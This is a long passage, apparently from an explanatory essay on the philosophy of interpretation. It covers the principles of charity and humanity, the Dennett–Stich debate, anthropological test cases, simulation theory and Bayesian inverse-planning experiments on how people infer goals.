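Elliott considers it a myth that Lewis wanted interpreters to make people out to be as rational as possible, an idea the word "rationality" has encouraged. Lewis thought that perfect reasoning would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts. Forgetting how rare a disease is could be one of those shortcuts, so an interpreter who follows Lewis doesn't have to choose the translation on which Ana gets the answer right.

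In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also decided that his original question had focused too much on Karl alone. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. A state of its hardware counts as storing a particular number because of what that state usually does in calculators of the same model. A faulty calculator in that state still stores the number, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects. Similarly, if Karl is in the state that normally plays the role of a desire for fame in human beings, he wants fame, even if the best interpretation of Karl considered by himself would not include that desire.

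This gives an important role to Karl's likeness to other members of his kind, who may not resemble the interpreter. If Karl were a Martian, a human interpreter would need to know how Martians' minds usually work. Even among humans, an interpreter with unusual habits of thought couldn't rely on her own case.

### Making people as rational as possible

Robert Williams does hold the view that Elliott says people wrongly attribute to Lewis. On his account, published in 2020 and discussed by Siantonas, the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes the best rational sense of how she is disposed to act, given her experience. Suppose a man often checks the BBC Sport website. He may want to know the football scores and believe that the site reports them reliably. But he would also check it if he wanted anteaters to belch and believed that his visits would make them belch. Both explanations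 make his visits a sensible way of getting what he wants. The first is better because he has often found the site reliable and has no reason to think it affects anteaters.

Williams therefore needs more than structural rationality, which requires people's attitudes to be consistent and their actions to serve their aims. He also needs substantive rationality, which concerns whether a particular belief or desire is reasonable in itself. This is harder to judge for desires than for beliefs. Siantonas suggests that it may be rational to take an interest in football because sport is a form of human excellence, or because following a team builds solidarity with other fans.

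These reasons are plausible, but an interpreter doesn't need them to choose the football explanation. She can just notice that many people care about football and hardly anyone cares whether anteaters belch. If the desires Williams counts as reasonable are the ones people find worth having, charity and humanity will agree about desires, because both depend on what people are like.

They can still disagree about beliefs. Suppose Ana gives up her job and makes her will. If "tavi" means "almost certainly", she is acting sensibly on a badly reasoned belief. If it means "possibly", she has reasoned well but is terrified of a 2 per cent risk. Williams's interpreter must decide which would be less irrational, while Grandy's must decide which is closer to how people's minds work. Grandy's question is easier here because the reasoning mistake is common, while such extreme fear is unusual unless Ana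 is generally anxious about her health.

Williams allows interpreters to use different theories of what makes a belief reasonable. Under a lenient theory, Ana's belief might count as reasonable because her way of estimating chances usually works well enough. The more mistakes count as reasonable under such a theory, the less difference it makes whether an interpreter follows Williams or Grandy.

### Can an interpreter do without charity?

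Davidson came to think that "charity" was a misleading name, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. He thought we can't understand people at all unless we see them as sharing a world with us and as logical, up to a point, in the way we are. If he was right, no interpreter can do without charity. But his argument may support the principle of humanity just as well.

Davidson illustrated the need for a shared world by describing how a child learns language from a teacher. Suppose the teacher says "dog" when a dog comes in, and the child repeats it. The lesson can succeed only if both are responding to the dog and both find other dogs similar to it. If the child thought this dog was more like the rug it was lying on than like other dogs, she couldn't learn the word this way. Davidson concluded that people must already generalise in much the same ways before they can share a language.

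This part of his argument supports humanity at least as well as charity. The child can't learn from evidence that dogs belong together, because she needs some sense of which things are similar before she can learn anything from evidence. And as long as her teacher groups things the same way, it is hard to see why that way must be more rational than every other. A guide from Lander University describes Davidson's later version of charity in similar terms. Under his principle of correspondence, an interpreter assumes that a speaker is responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. He paired this with a principle of coherence, under which the interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought.

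The need for logical consistency favours charity more clearly. If a translation has a man both affirming and denying every sentence he utters, an interpreter can't say what he believes. It wouldn't help if she were equally inconsistent, because then nobody could say what she believed either. Similarity between two minds helps interpretation only if both are consistent enough to have definite beliefs.

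But neither part of the argument shows that an interpreter should make people as rational, or as much like herself, as possible. Gibson distinguishes between a threshold, which anyone must reach to have beliefs and desires, and a rule to maximise, which an interpreter uses to choose among interpretations. Davidson's argument supports only a threshold. Ana is logical enough and similar enough to the linguist to reach it whether "tavi" means "possibly" or "almost certainly", so the linguist needs another reason to choose between the two meanings.

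## Is the standard of interpretation rationality or likeness to the interpreter?

Davidson's argument left the linguist unable to choose between two translations of "tavi", because Ana is rational enough to have beliefs under either translation. Around 1980, Dennett and the philosopher Stephen Stich disagreed about how people make such choices in everyday life. Dennett held that we attribute to a creature the beliefs and desires it ought to have, while Stich held that we attribute them by comparing the creature with ourselves.

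Dennett later drew the contrast in general terms in "Mid-Term Examination", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An interpreter following a normative principle attributes the attitudes a creature "ought to have" in its circumstances, while one following a projective principle attributes those she thinks she would have there herself. Fodor and Lepore quote the passage in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*.

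### What a creature ought to believe

Dennett's usual example was a computer that plays chess. Someone who knows its program can predict its moves from its design, which Dennett called taking the design stance. Most opponents instead ask what a good move would be, given the computer's information about the game, and expect it to make that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he called anything that people can usefully predict this way an intentional system, whether or not it is conscious.

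In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that was later reprinted, Stich (2011) quotes three rough rules that Dennett gave for taking the intentional stance. A creature has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. And it does what would be rational given those beliefs and desires. A farmer who hears a fox outside the henhouse can use all three rules to predict that the fox, which can smell the hens and needs food, will look for a way in.

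Dennett expected a future theory of rationality, related to logic and decision theory, to replace these rules. His standard was an ideal intentional system, which would believe everything that follows logically from its other beliefs. He knew that no real creature meets this standard, and much of his dispute with Stich concerns what an interpreter should say when somebody fails to meet it.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

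Stich imagines buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him 2 cents too little in change. Suppose a glass costs 10 cents and the customer pays with a quarter. The boy owes 15 cents but hands over 13.

Dennett wrote that when someone does something unexpected, we first look for a fact they may have missed or a goal we hadn't considered, and only then question their rationality. Two such explanations fit the boy who gives 13 cents in change when he owes 15. He may think a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or he may know the right change but want to keep 2 cents. Either way, he reasons correctly. Stich says he would first assume instead that the boy isn't yet very good at mental arithmetic.

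On Stich's view, the boy knows the price and what a quarter is worth, wants to give the correct change, and wrongly believes that the correct change is 13 cents. An ideally rational boy could not have all these beliefs at once, because the price and the value of the coin together imply that he owes 15 cents.

Dennett could say that the boy's mistake falls outside the intentional stance, since he wrote that predicting lapses is in principle beyond its scope. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett admitted that chess players do predict lapses, such as an opponent forgetting about a knight once the queen has moved. But he regarded these predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness, and thought that anyone who made them rigorous would end up describing the player's design. On this approach, the customer can still say that the boy knows the price and wants to be fair, but to explain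 the 13 cents she must describe how he subtracts, and perhaps how he loses count on his fingers.

An account of how the boy subtracts would help to explain his mistake, but we would still need to say that he has a false belief. If the customer wonders why the boy looks untroubled as he hands over the coins, the obvious answer is that he thinks 13 cents is right.

She could also test the three explanations by staying at the stand all afternoon. If the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, he will give 2 cents too little to anyone who pays with one. If he is a cheat, he will probably be more careful with customers who count their change. If he is bad at sums, his mistakes will vary in size and will sometimes cost him money. Dennett and Stich disagree about which explanation she should favour before she has this evidence. Stich's choice seems the better starting assumption, because many children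 make mistakes in subtraction and hardly any think a quarter is worth 23 cents.

Stich explains this prior by saying that we can imagine making the mistake ourselves. But an adult customer probably wouldn't get this sum wrong. She recognises the mistake because she used to make it, or because she has watched children learning arithmetic. The case is therefore better evidence against assuming perfect rationality than for using oneself as the standard.

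### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Two of Stich's other cases involve workers at a factory. In one, Oscar is an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data logically implied a certain equation, which any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger. But Oscar has an excellent defence, because nobody knew that the data implied the equation until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident.

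Otto only has to memorise a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He says he had memorised the list, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. Nobody will accept this. People will suspect he was asleep, hadn't learned the list or had a sinister motive.

Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs, so an interpreter who expects everyone to see all the consequences of their beliefs should find the two failures equally puzzling. In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett had cited Quine to support his doubts about attributing inconsistent beliefs. Stich answers that Quine was suspicious only of obvious inconsistencies. He adds that Quine's translator puts herself in the speaker's place, and she knows that she often reasons badly herself.

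Someone who prefers rationality as the standard could lower it to what a person with limited time and knowledge ought to work out. Oscar would then be rational and Otto would not. But this reply doesn't deal with a third case, in which an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He can see an asteroid through the window and knows its gravity is pulling on the craft, but he forgets to include it in his calculation. Even by this lower standard, he should have remembered, yet his mistake is easy to understand because people often forget things that are in front of them.

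Stich finds the same problem with desires. In his example, Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar at the checkout, buys it and gobbles it down. Under Dennett's second rule he shouldn't want it, but we have no trouble saying that he does.

### Can Dennett keep the word "ought"?

One possible defence of Dennett's view relies on evolution. Dennett suggested that we could take the intentional stance even towards creatures on another planet, provided natural selection had shaped them. As Stich reads the argument, selection favours true beliefs and therefore rational ways of forming them. He rejects both steps. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry may then treat every similar berry as poisonous. Most of its new beliefs may be false, but if it has plenty of other food, they do it little harm and could save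 its life. Even a method that usually leads to true beliefs may be logically invalid.

If Dennett defined rationality as whatever natural selection favours, an interpreter would have to study a creature's body, habitat and history before she could say what it ought to believe. One attraction of the intentional stance was that it made such research unnecessary.

Fodor and Lepore object to a different part of the argument. Dennett thought that every attribution of belief involves some interpretation and so doesn't simply report facts. But whether a species survived because it tended to believe truths is a question of fact. They add that if evolution did guarantee that our beliefs are mostly true, epistemologists could refute scepticism by consulting the fossil record.

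A more promising defence allows for imperfect reasoners. Dennett considered specifying, for each kind of creature, which conclusions it actually draws from its beliefs. At first he compared this to adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal with up to a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn a good deal about one another's beliefs and desires from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of norms.

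Stich prefers this version but doubts that any such framework exists. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is some food. He thinks we barely understand these questions, though we readily attribute beliefs to philosophers and frogs. The question about Descartes is clearer than he suggests, since historians can discuss how good Descartes's evidence was, but it is much harder to see what could settle the question about the frog.

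### To believe something is to be like me

Stich set out his own theory in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Suppose Ben says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury." According to Stich, Ben is claiming that Andrea has a belief, meaning an internal state that interacts with her perceptions, desires and other beliefs in the way that beliefs do. He is also giving a short performance, uttering the words "lead floats on mercury" as if he were asserting them himself. His whole statement means that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally underlie his own sincere assertion of those words.

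Stich adapted the idea of a performance from Davidson's account of reported speech. His view is close to one Quine had put forward, that people act out the states of mind they attribute to others, even to a mouse. Stich distinguished three ways in which two beliefs can be alike. They can have similar causes and effects, belong to similar networks of other beliefs, or be expressed in words that refer to the same things.

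The context determines how much each kind of likeness matters. Stich imagines two producers of a quiz show choosing questions for a girl called Alice, whom they don't want to win the grand prize. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection is natural because Alice can recite the equation. If she had to use it to solve a problem, the same producer might well deny that she knew it.

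Stich's main evidence that likeness comes in degrees is the case of Mrs. T, whom he describes in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of the book. She worked for his family when he was a child and had been deeply shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, whether McKinley was dead, or what dying was. Nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she still believed it. Yet her belief had become less like Stich's gradually, with no particular moment at which she stopped holding it.

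By itself, this case doesn't favour Stich over Davidson. Davidson also held that nobody can have a belief about something without many other true beliefs about it, and Mrs. T had lost hers. Another of Stich's examples separates the two explanations better. He imagines future scientists who have a radically new theory of hydrogen and say that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When he asks people whether this is the same belief we would express in those words, they tend to answer both yes and no. The difference between the scientists' beliefs and ours can explain this hesitation, but a lack of true beliefs can't, because the scientists presumably know more about hydrogen than we do.

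Stich thought the likeness must also extend to a person's internal processes. Dennett disagreed. He imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally runs on a quite different program. Dennett thought that attributing Mary's beliefs to the robots would predict both robots' actions equally well. But he admitted that we would have to think again if we found that some "people" were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich pointed out that the intentional stance would still predict the puppets' behaviour. Both men thought we would nevertheless deny that the puppets have beliefs. If so, having beliefs involves more than being predictable from the intentional stance.

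### Who is the measure?

Stich called his position "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. In *Reply to Egan* he accepts that, on his 1983 account, attributions of belief are vague, context-dependent and relative to the observer. A physicist and her neighbour may disagree about whether a child believes that E = mc² without either being mistaken, because the child's belief is fairly similar to the neighbour's and very different from the physicist's.

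Fodor and Lepore think the projective view makes other people's minds depend absurdly on the interpreter. In their example, a three-year-old hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths and realises that his father has beliefs about it which he, the child, can't understand or express. This thought seems true. But if having a belief means being in the state that would lead the child to say certain words, and the child has no such words, the thought contradicts itself. They compare the view to the idea that mountains exist only if someone can say that they do.

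Stich has at least a partial reply. He distinguishes between having a belief and having a belief that an interpreter can describe. The father's state can count as a belief because of how it interacts with his perceptions, desires and other beliefs, even if the child has no sentence for it and so can't say what his father believes.

Relativity to an interpreter also doesn't make attributions arbitrary. Fodor and Lepore themselves point out that there may be a plain fact about whether John is in the kind of state that would normally make Smith say it is raining. If John is, Smith is right when he says that John believes it is raining. The answer may differ for another interpreter, but Smith's attribution can still be false.

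According to Stich, Dennett also thought it a philosopher's myth that every belief has a single, precise content. Dennett's *True Believers* describes two opposing views of belief. On one, having a particular belief is a matter of internal fact, like having caught a particular virus. On the other, it is more like having style or talent.

Both men also thought that attribution breaks down in cases of severe madness. Dennett's reason was that the person has become too irrational for the intentional stance to work, while Stich's was that the connections among the person's beliefs are too unlike our own. These views have different implications for a perfectly logical being who, on learning the axioms of arithmetic, immediately believed every theorem that follows from them. She would be an ideal subject for Dennett, but an interpreter following Stich might hesitate to say that she shares our belief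 that 7 is prime, because hers would come with countless conclusions that we have never drawn. In many conversations this difference wouldn't matter, so she might often still count as sharing our beliefs.

### Interpreting people from another culture

If Stich is right, anthropologists and historians should often find it hard to say what the people they study believe. In the early 1980s, Steven Lukes, Graham Macdonald and Philip Pettit discussed the principle of humanity as a guide for social science. It seems well suited to that role because it lets an interpreter attribute false beliefs when she can explain them. But an interpreter who follows it may mistake an unfamiliar way of thinking for a familiar one.

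Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, use some of the best test cases to argue against strict versions of charity. In one, the philosopher John Kekes, drawing on the work of the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, reported that the Nuer, a people of the upper Nile, affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. There would be no contradiction if "is" worked here as it does in "a whale is a mammal". Kekes thought that it expressed identity, in which case the Nuer contradict themselves, since if A is identical with B, B is identical with A.

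A strict rule of charity would require the translator to find another meaning for "is". Thagard and Nisbett reply that an anthropologist who has learned the language from talk about many subjects may have better evidence for her translation than for the assumption that the Nuer are always consistent. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs about one subject while reasoning logically about others, because their beliefs form partly separate systems. This is a sound argument against the strict rule, but it doesn't show that Kekes was right about "is".

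Under the principle of humanity, the interpretation may depend on who is interpreting. Someone who grew up believing that the Father is God and the Son is God, but that the Father is not the Son, may readily take the Nuer at their word, while someone without such beliefs may look harder for a translation that removes the contradiction. Both would be following Grandy's advice, but starting from different patterns.

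Thagard and Nisbett take another case from the anthropologist Ernest Gellner. The Berbers of central Morocco call certain men *agurram* and generally believe that God selects them, but the ordinary tribesmen who use their services actually make the selection. Gellner thought the role depends on this difference between belief and reality. He argued that an interpreter determined to defend such concepts against the charge of incoherence is "bound to misdescribe the social situation".

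It isn't clear that the Berbers hold contradictory beliefs, since a tribesman can believe that God chose a man without also believing that he and his neighbours did. But an interpreter who only wanted to make their statements true could still go wrong by translating the phrase for "chosen by God" as "chosen by the neighbours", which would remove the mistake that Gellner thought essential to the institution.

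An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can attribute the mistake to the Berbers if she can explain why they make it. She may recall that cardinals elect a pope by voting and that many Catholics believe the Holy Spirit guides the cardinals. This comparison makes the Berber belief easier to understand, but it could also mislead her. Catholics know that the cardinals vote, whereas the Berbers may keep their belief only because they don't think of themselves as choosing anyone.

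Historians of philosophy can't question the people they interpret. The *Mozi*, an early Chinese text, argues that ghosts exist and punish the wicked. It cites eyewitness reports, but also says that belief in ghosts makes people behave better. An interpreter reluctant to attribute a false belief to a serious thinker might conclude that the author only wanted others to believe in ghosts. Under the principle of humanity, she can accept that he believed in them himself, because many people would believe in ghosts if enough people they trusted reported seeing them.

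Chad Hansen and Bryan Van Norden have applied ideas from the philosophy of interpretation to early Chinese thought. Van Norden uses the principle of humanity, so he can attribute false beliefs to a writer when the writer's language and society explain how people substantially like us could have held them. He interprets the followers of Mozi as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and the followers of Confucius as having a form of virtue ethics, which focuses on good character and a flourishing life. These labels make an ancient dispute easier to follow, but they come from modern philosophy, and the principle of humanity can't show that the ancient writers divided up ethics the same way.

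The principle is therefore better at revealing some differences than others. It allows for very different beliefs if people reached them in a way the interpreter recognises, such as believing in ghosts because of testimony. If people form or connect their beliefs in a way she doesn't recognise, the principle gives her a reason to reinterpret what they say until the difference disappears. Fieldwork can reduce this danger. An anthropologist who has spent years with the Nuer can imagine more ways of thinking than she could when she arrived, so she can accept interpretations she would once have found too strange.

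### Capturing the speaker's own point of view

The dispute between Dennett and Stich mainly concerns which attitudes a person has. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends a form of charity for determining what a person's words refer to. He imagines a hiker who suddenly meets a bear. An interpreter can work out what the hiker believes and wants by imagining herself in his place, or by applying a theory of how people react to danger. But neither method tells her what the word "bear" refers to in his language. Jackman thinks charity determines what words refer to, not which attitudes a person has, so his form of charity is compatible with either account of how people work out one another's attitudes.

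Jackman extends Wilson's rule about names to a speaker's whole language, so that words refer to whatever would make the speaker's commitments true as far as possible. These commitments include things she takes for granted as well as beliefs she would readily state. One commitment has more weight than another if she would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two was false.

The weighting helps with an apparent counterexample. A man walking down a street feels drops of water from an air conditioner and says, "It's raining." If "rain" included such drops, his statement would be true. But he presumably also thinks that rain falls from the sky, and he would withdraw his statement if he saw the air conditioner. His belief about the sky therefore has more weight, and "rain" should keep its ordinary meaning.

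Jackman argues that charity follows from the connection between interpreting other people and interpreting oneself. When we interpret others charitably, he thinks, we are trying to capture their first-person point of view from the outside. That point of view favours charity because a person can admit that some of his beliefs are probably false, but can't call a particular belief false without giving it up. So when he considers what his own words refer to, he will choose things that fit what he believes. An interpreter who wants to know what the words mean to him has reason to do the same.

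This form of charity needn't hide the mistake Gellner described. The Berbers have many beliefs about the men they call *agurram*, such as who they are and what services they provide, and presumably many about God. If the interpreter changed the meaning of "God" to make one belief about these men true, she would probably make many others false. She does better to translate the word as usual and conclude that the Berbers are mistaken about how the men are chosen.

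The interpreter's own beliefs still affect the result, because she has to decide which of the speaker's commitments are true. An interpreter who believed that God selected the *agurram* could translate every word the same way and find no mistake.

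## How can an interpreter's own mind serve as a model of someone else's?

Grandy thought interpreters use themselves as the model, and later philosophers worked out in detail how one mind could model another. An interpreter who imagines herself in the place of the hiker who met a bear is using simulation. According to theory theory, people normally rely instead on general knowledge about minds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, simulation theorists trace their idea to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century. It took its modern form in 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper offering it as an alternative to theory theory. Goldman joined them in 1989 with *Interpretation Psychologized*.

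### Deciding without acting

An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use this comparison to explain simulation theory, though they go on to reject the theory. To build the model, the engineer needs a little theory to know which features of the plane to copy, but she doesn't have to calculate how the plane will behave. Imagining the test wouldn't help her unless she already knew a good deal about planes. But someone who wants to predict another person's decision can run a real test, using her own mind as the model, because she also makes human decisions.

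Nadia wants to predict what her neighbour Tom would do if he heard footsteps in his basement at night, a case adapted from one of Gordon's. She pretends that there are footsteps below, while keeping her real beliefs that an intruder is the most likely cause and that intruders can be dangerous. She adjusts for any differences she knows of between herself and Tom. Then she reasons about what to do as she ordinarily would, but from this mixture of real and pretended inputs. Simulation theorists call this reasoning "off-line" because she doesn't act on the decision she reaches. She decides to call the police, and so predicts that Tom would call them. If she had remembered that Tom's dog sleeps in the basement, she would have decided to go back to sleep and predicted that he would do the same.

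Goldman set two conditions for such a prediction to succeed. The interpreter must start from mental states like the other person's, and the process that takes her from those states to a decision must be like his, though she needn't know how it works. If Nadia forgets the dog, she doesn't meet the first condition. If Tom panics where she would stop and think, the second isn't met, and more facts about his basement won't help her.

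Explaining an action takes some trial and error. Stich and Nichols imagine that a stranger approaches a restaurant table and starts speaking a foreign language. The diners can look for beliefs and desires that would have led them to do the same. He may want to ask something and think they speak only that language, or he may want to impress them or make them laugh. If they know he is dour, they can drop the last explanation, but many others will remain. Goldman thought interpreters then choose the beliefs that are "natural for us". Gordon proposed a "principle of least pretending", under which an interpreter prefers the explanation that departs least from the world as she takes it to be. Both proposals act as priors that favour interpretations close to the interpreter's own mind, as the principle of humanity does.

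### Could it all be theory?

If theory theory is true, people use a theory that few of them can state. Supporters of the view reply that the knowledge is tacit. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares it to knowledge of grammar. Speakers can tell whether a sentence of their language is grammatical without being able to give the rules, and many cognitive scientists explain this by saying that speakers know the rules tacitly. People might likewise have tacit knowledge of how beliefs and desires combine to produce actions.

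Goldman doubted that people understand each other by applying a tacit theory of mind, because philosophers who try to state the laws of everyday psychology produce very few, and those are vague or false. He also found it hard to believe that children could all work out the same theory by the age of five or six. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists haven't managed to write a complete grammar of any language either, yet small children learn their language quickly and end up with much the same grammar as their neighbours. Nobody suggests that they judge sentences by simulation. This answers Goldman's objections, but it shows only that a tacit theory of mind is possible.

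Gordon also argued that simulation is more economical, because a person who can already make decisions doesn't need to store a second body of information about how decisions work. Stich and Nichols answer that this advantage disappears once we compare the two accounts as wholes. Simulation does require some extra abilities, since people must reason from pretended beliefs without coming to hold them and keep the resulting decisions from turning into actions. But people need many of these abilities anyway to think about what they would do themselves if, for example, they heard footsteps in the basement.

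### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Simulation theorists disagree about what happens between imagining Tom's situation and concluding something about Tom. Goldman's version has three stages. Nadia's reasoning produces a pretended decision to call the police. She then notices this state by introspection and classifies it as an intention. Finally, she attributes the same kind of intention to Tom. She therefore has to recognise her own states before she can attribute them to anyone else, and Goldman concluded that our grasp of concepts such as belief and intention must come mainly from our own case. He also uses introspection to avoid the regress that troubled Gibson. Nadia doesn't need to interpret herself before she interprets Tom, because she knows by introspection what state she is in.

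Gordon rejects the second and third stages. On his account, Nadia imagines being Tom, with his house and his dog, and decides what to do. She doesn't reason that she would call the police and that Tom is like her. She also doesn't need introspection to report her own beliefs. If someone asks whether she believes that Neptune has rings, she considers Neptune itself, and if she concludes that it has rings, she can put "I believe that" before her conclusion. Gordon borrowed this procedure, called an ascent routine, from the philosopher Gareth Evans and applied it to other people. He suggested that saying "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" amounts to proposing a simulation of Smith and asserting within it that Dewey won.

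John Michael, in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, describes a case that Gordon's account has trouble explaining. Sammy says, "The Yankees will win," and Gertrude realises that he is in despair about it. He could have said the same words in hope or as a plain prediction, and his reaction to hearing that the Yankees had lost would differ in each case. Gertrude can use an ascent routine to arrive at the thought that the Yankees will win, but not to work out Sammy's attitude towards it. Goldman suggested that people tell their own attitudes apart by a few features they can introspect: how certain they are, how good or bad the prospect seems, and how their bodies feel. Hope would be positive and fairly uncertain, while despair would be negative and nearly certain.

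Michael thinks these features can guide an interpreter without her introspecting. He cites experiments by Persaud and colleagues in which people picked cards from packs with different payoffs and bet on their own choices. They chose better than chance, but didn't bet more when they were right. They bet much better if they had first ranked the packs and said which one they would pick from. Michael takes this to show that people become aware of such feelings by predicting their own behaviour. The result could equally show that the questions prompted them to introspect, so the experiments don't settle the disagreement between Gordon and Goldman.

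Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, is more interested in abilities than in the mechanism. She claims that thinking about someone's thoughts requires thinking about whatever those thoughts are about. She compares this to thinking about possibilities. A driver who wonders what will happen if the bridge is closed uses the same abilities as one who believes that it is closed, and it would make no sense to say that she had one theory about actual bridges and another about possible ones. Similarly, an interpreter predicting what a doctor will conclude from a rash and a fever has to think about rashes and fevers, and a psychology book with no medicine in it wouldn't help her.

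Heal allows that people also know some general truths about minds, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she denies that they have a theory detailed enough to show what a particular set of beliefs will lead to. Such a theory would have to specify which of the many things a doctor knows are relevant to a particular patient, and what the doctor will do when the case isn't typical. Nobody has managed to write one, though people deal with such cases every day by thinking about the patient.

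In this kind of simulation, the interpreter thinks about rashes and fevers to see which diagnosis the symptoms support and which further tests would make sense. These are rational connections, and Heal holds that thoughts explain what people do by making it rationally intelligible. But if the doctor makes a bad diagnosis because he has been awake for thirty hours, the interpreter can't discover this by thinking about the patient. Goldman's interpreter has a better chance, provided that tiredness affects her own reasoning similarly and she can recreate its effects in imagination.

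In *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Robins discusses two assumptions that Davies and Tony Stone formulated for different kinds of simulation. The first is that, other things being equal, another person's mental life would be the way mine would be in the same circumstances. The second is that, other things being equal, a person's mental life will be the way it *should* be in those circumstances. Goldman's version of simulation depends on the first assumption, so it is closer to the principle of humanity, while Heal's depends on the second and is closer to the principle of charity.

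A roulette player who bets on black after six reds shows how Heal's and Goldman's accounts differ. Heal's interpreter thinks about roulette, and if she thinks well, she finds no reason to expect black. Goldman's interpreter may be tempted by the gambler's fallacy herself and predict the bet. In practice the two can easily agree, because Heal's interpreter has only her own thinking to go by and may commit the fallacy too. But if someone explains to both of them why the earlier spins don't matter, Heal's interpreter has reason to correct her reasoning about the wheel, while Goldman's would predict the player better by keeping the mistake in her simulation.

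### Inverse planning

Psychologists have given this search for explanations a mathematical form called inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts from what someone did and works back to the goal. It uses Bayes's rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the likelihood by the prior for each goal, the interpreter scales the results to add up to 1.

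She also needs a rule for getting from goals to actions. If she assumed that people always choose the best option, a single odd step would rule out the correct goal for good. Inverse planners therefore usually adopt a noisy choice rule, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(option) ∝ e^(β × value)

Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best one. At β = 1, each extra unit of value makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

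A woman leaves her office, walks past a café on the corner and buys coffee at one farther away. Reaching the near café takes 1 unit of effort, and reaching the far one takes 3. An interpreter considers two hypotheses and assumes β is 1.

- **She prefers the far café.** Its coffee is worth 5 to her and the near café's is worth 2. After subtracting the effort, the far café comes to 2 and the near one to 1, so she chooses the far one with probability 0.73.
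- **She likes them equally.** Each is worth 3, so the far café comes to 0 and the near one to 2. She chooses the far one with probability 0.12.

If the interpreter first thought the hypotheses equally likely, the probability that the woman prefers the far café is now 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. With β at 2, it would be 0.98, because someone who chooses that reliably would rarely walk the extra distance unless she preferred the far café.

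Now suppose the woman didn't know the near café was there. She would have gone to the far one under either hypothesis, so her walk is no evidence about her tastes, and the probability returns to 0.5.

### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this formula. Participants watched animations of a dot moving across a grid and were told it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Whenever the animation paused, participants rated how likely each goal was.

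Their judgments depended on which other routes the alien could have taken. When it went around a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely, since the shortest way to either one went around the wall. When it went around a wall with a gap, they thought B less likely, because an alien bound for B could have gone straight through.

In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the route and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three models of inverse planning and a rule of thumb. One model assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal, another that its goal could change along the way, and the third that it might make a stop before its final goal. The rule of thumb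 used only the latest move. The table gives each one's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What people judged | Participants | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a stop | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at this moment | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier moment | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

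The best inverse-planning model always did very well, but the rule of thumb came close in the first two experiments because an alien's latest move usually points towards its goal. When that move fitted goals A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier gone around a wall with a gap, participants still thought A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave them about the same probability.

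A different model matched people's judgements best in the third experiment, and the researchers fitted β and the models' other settings to the answers in each experiment. This makes the high correlations somewhat less impressive, although the researchers used a statistical check against overfitting. Baker and colleagues suggest that people worked out from the animations what sort of goals the aliens had. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also best explained the aliens' movements.

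These results are compatible with both theory theory and simulation, as Baker and colleagues recognise. Their formula requires the probability of each action given each goal. An interpreter could get this by applying a theory of how a nearly rational agent plans, or by setting herself each goal in turn and seeing how strongly she is inclined to act as the other person did. The rest of the calculation would be the same.

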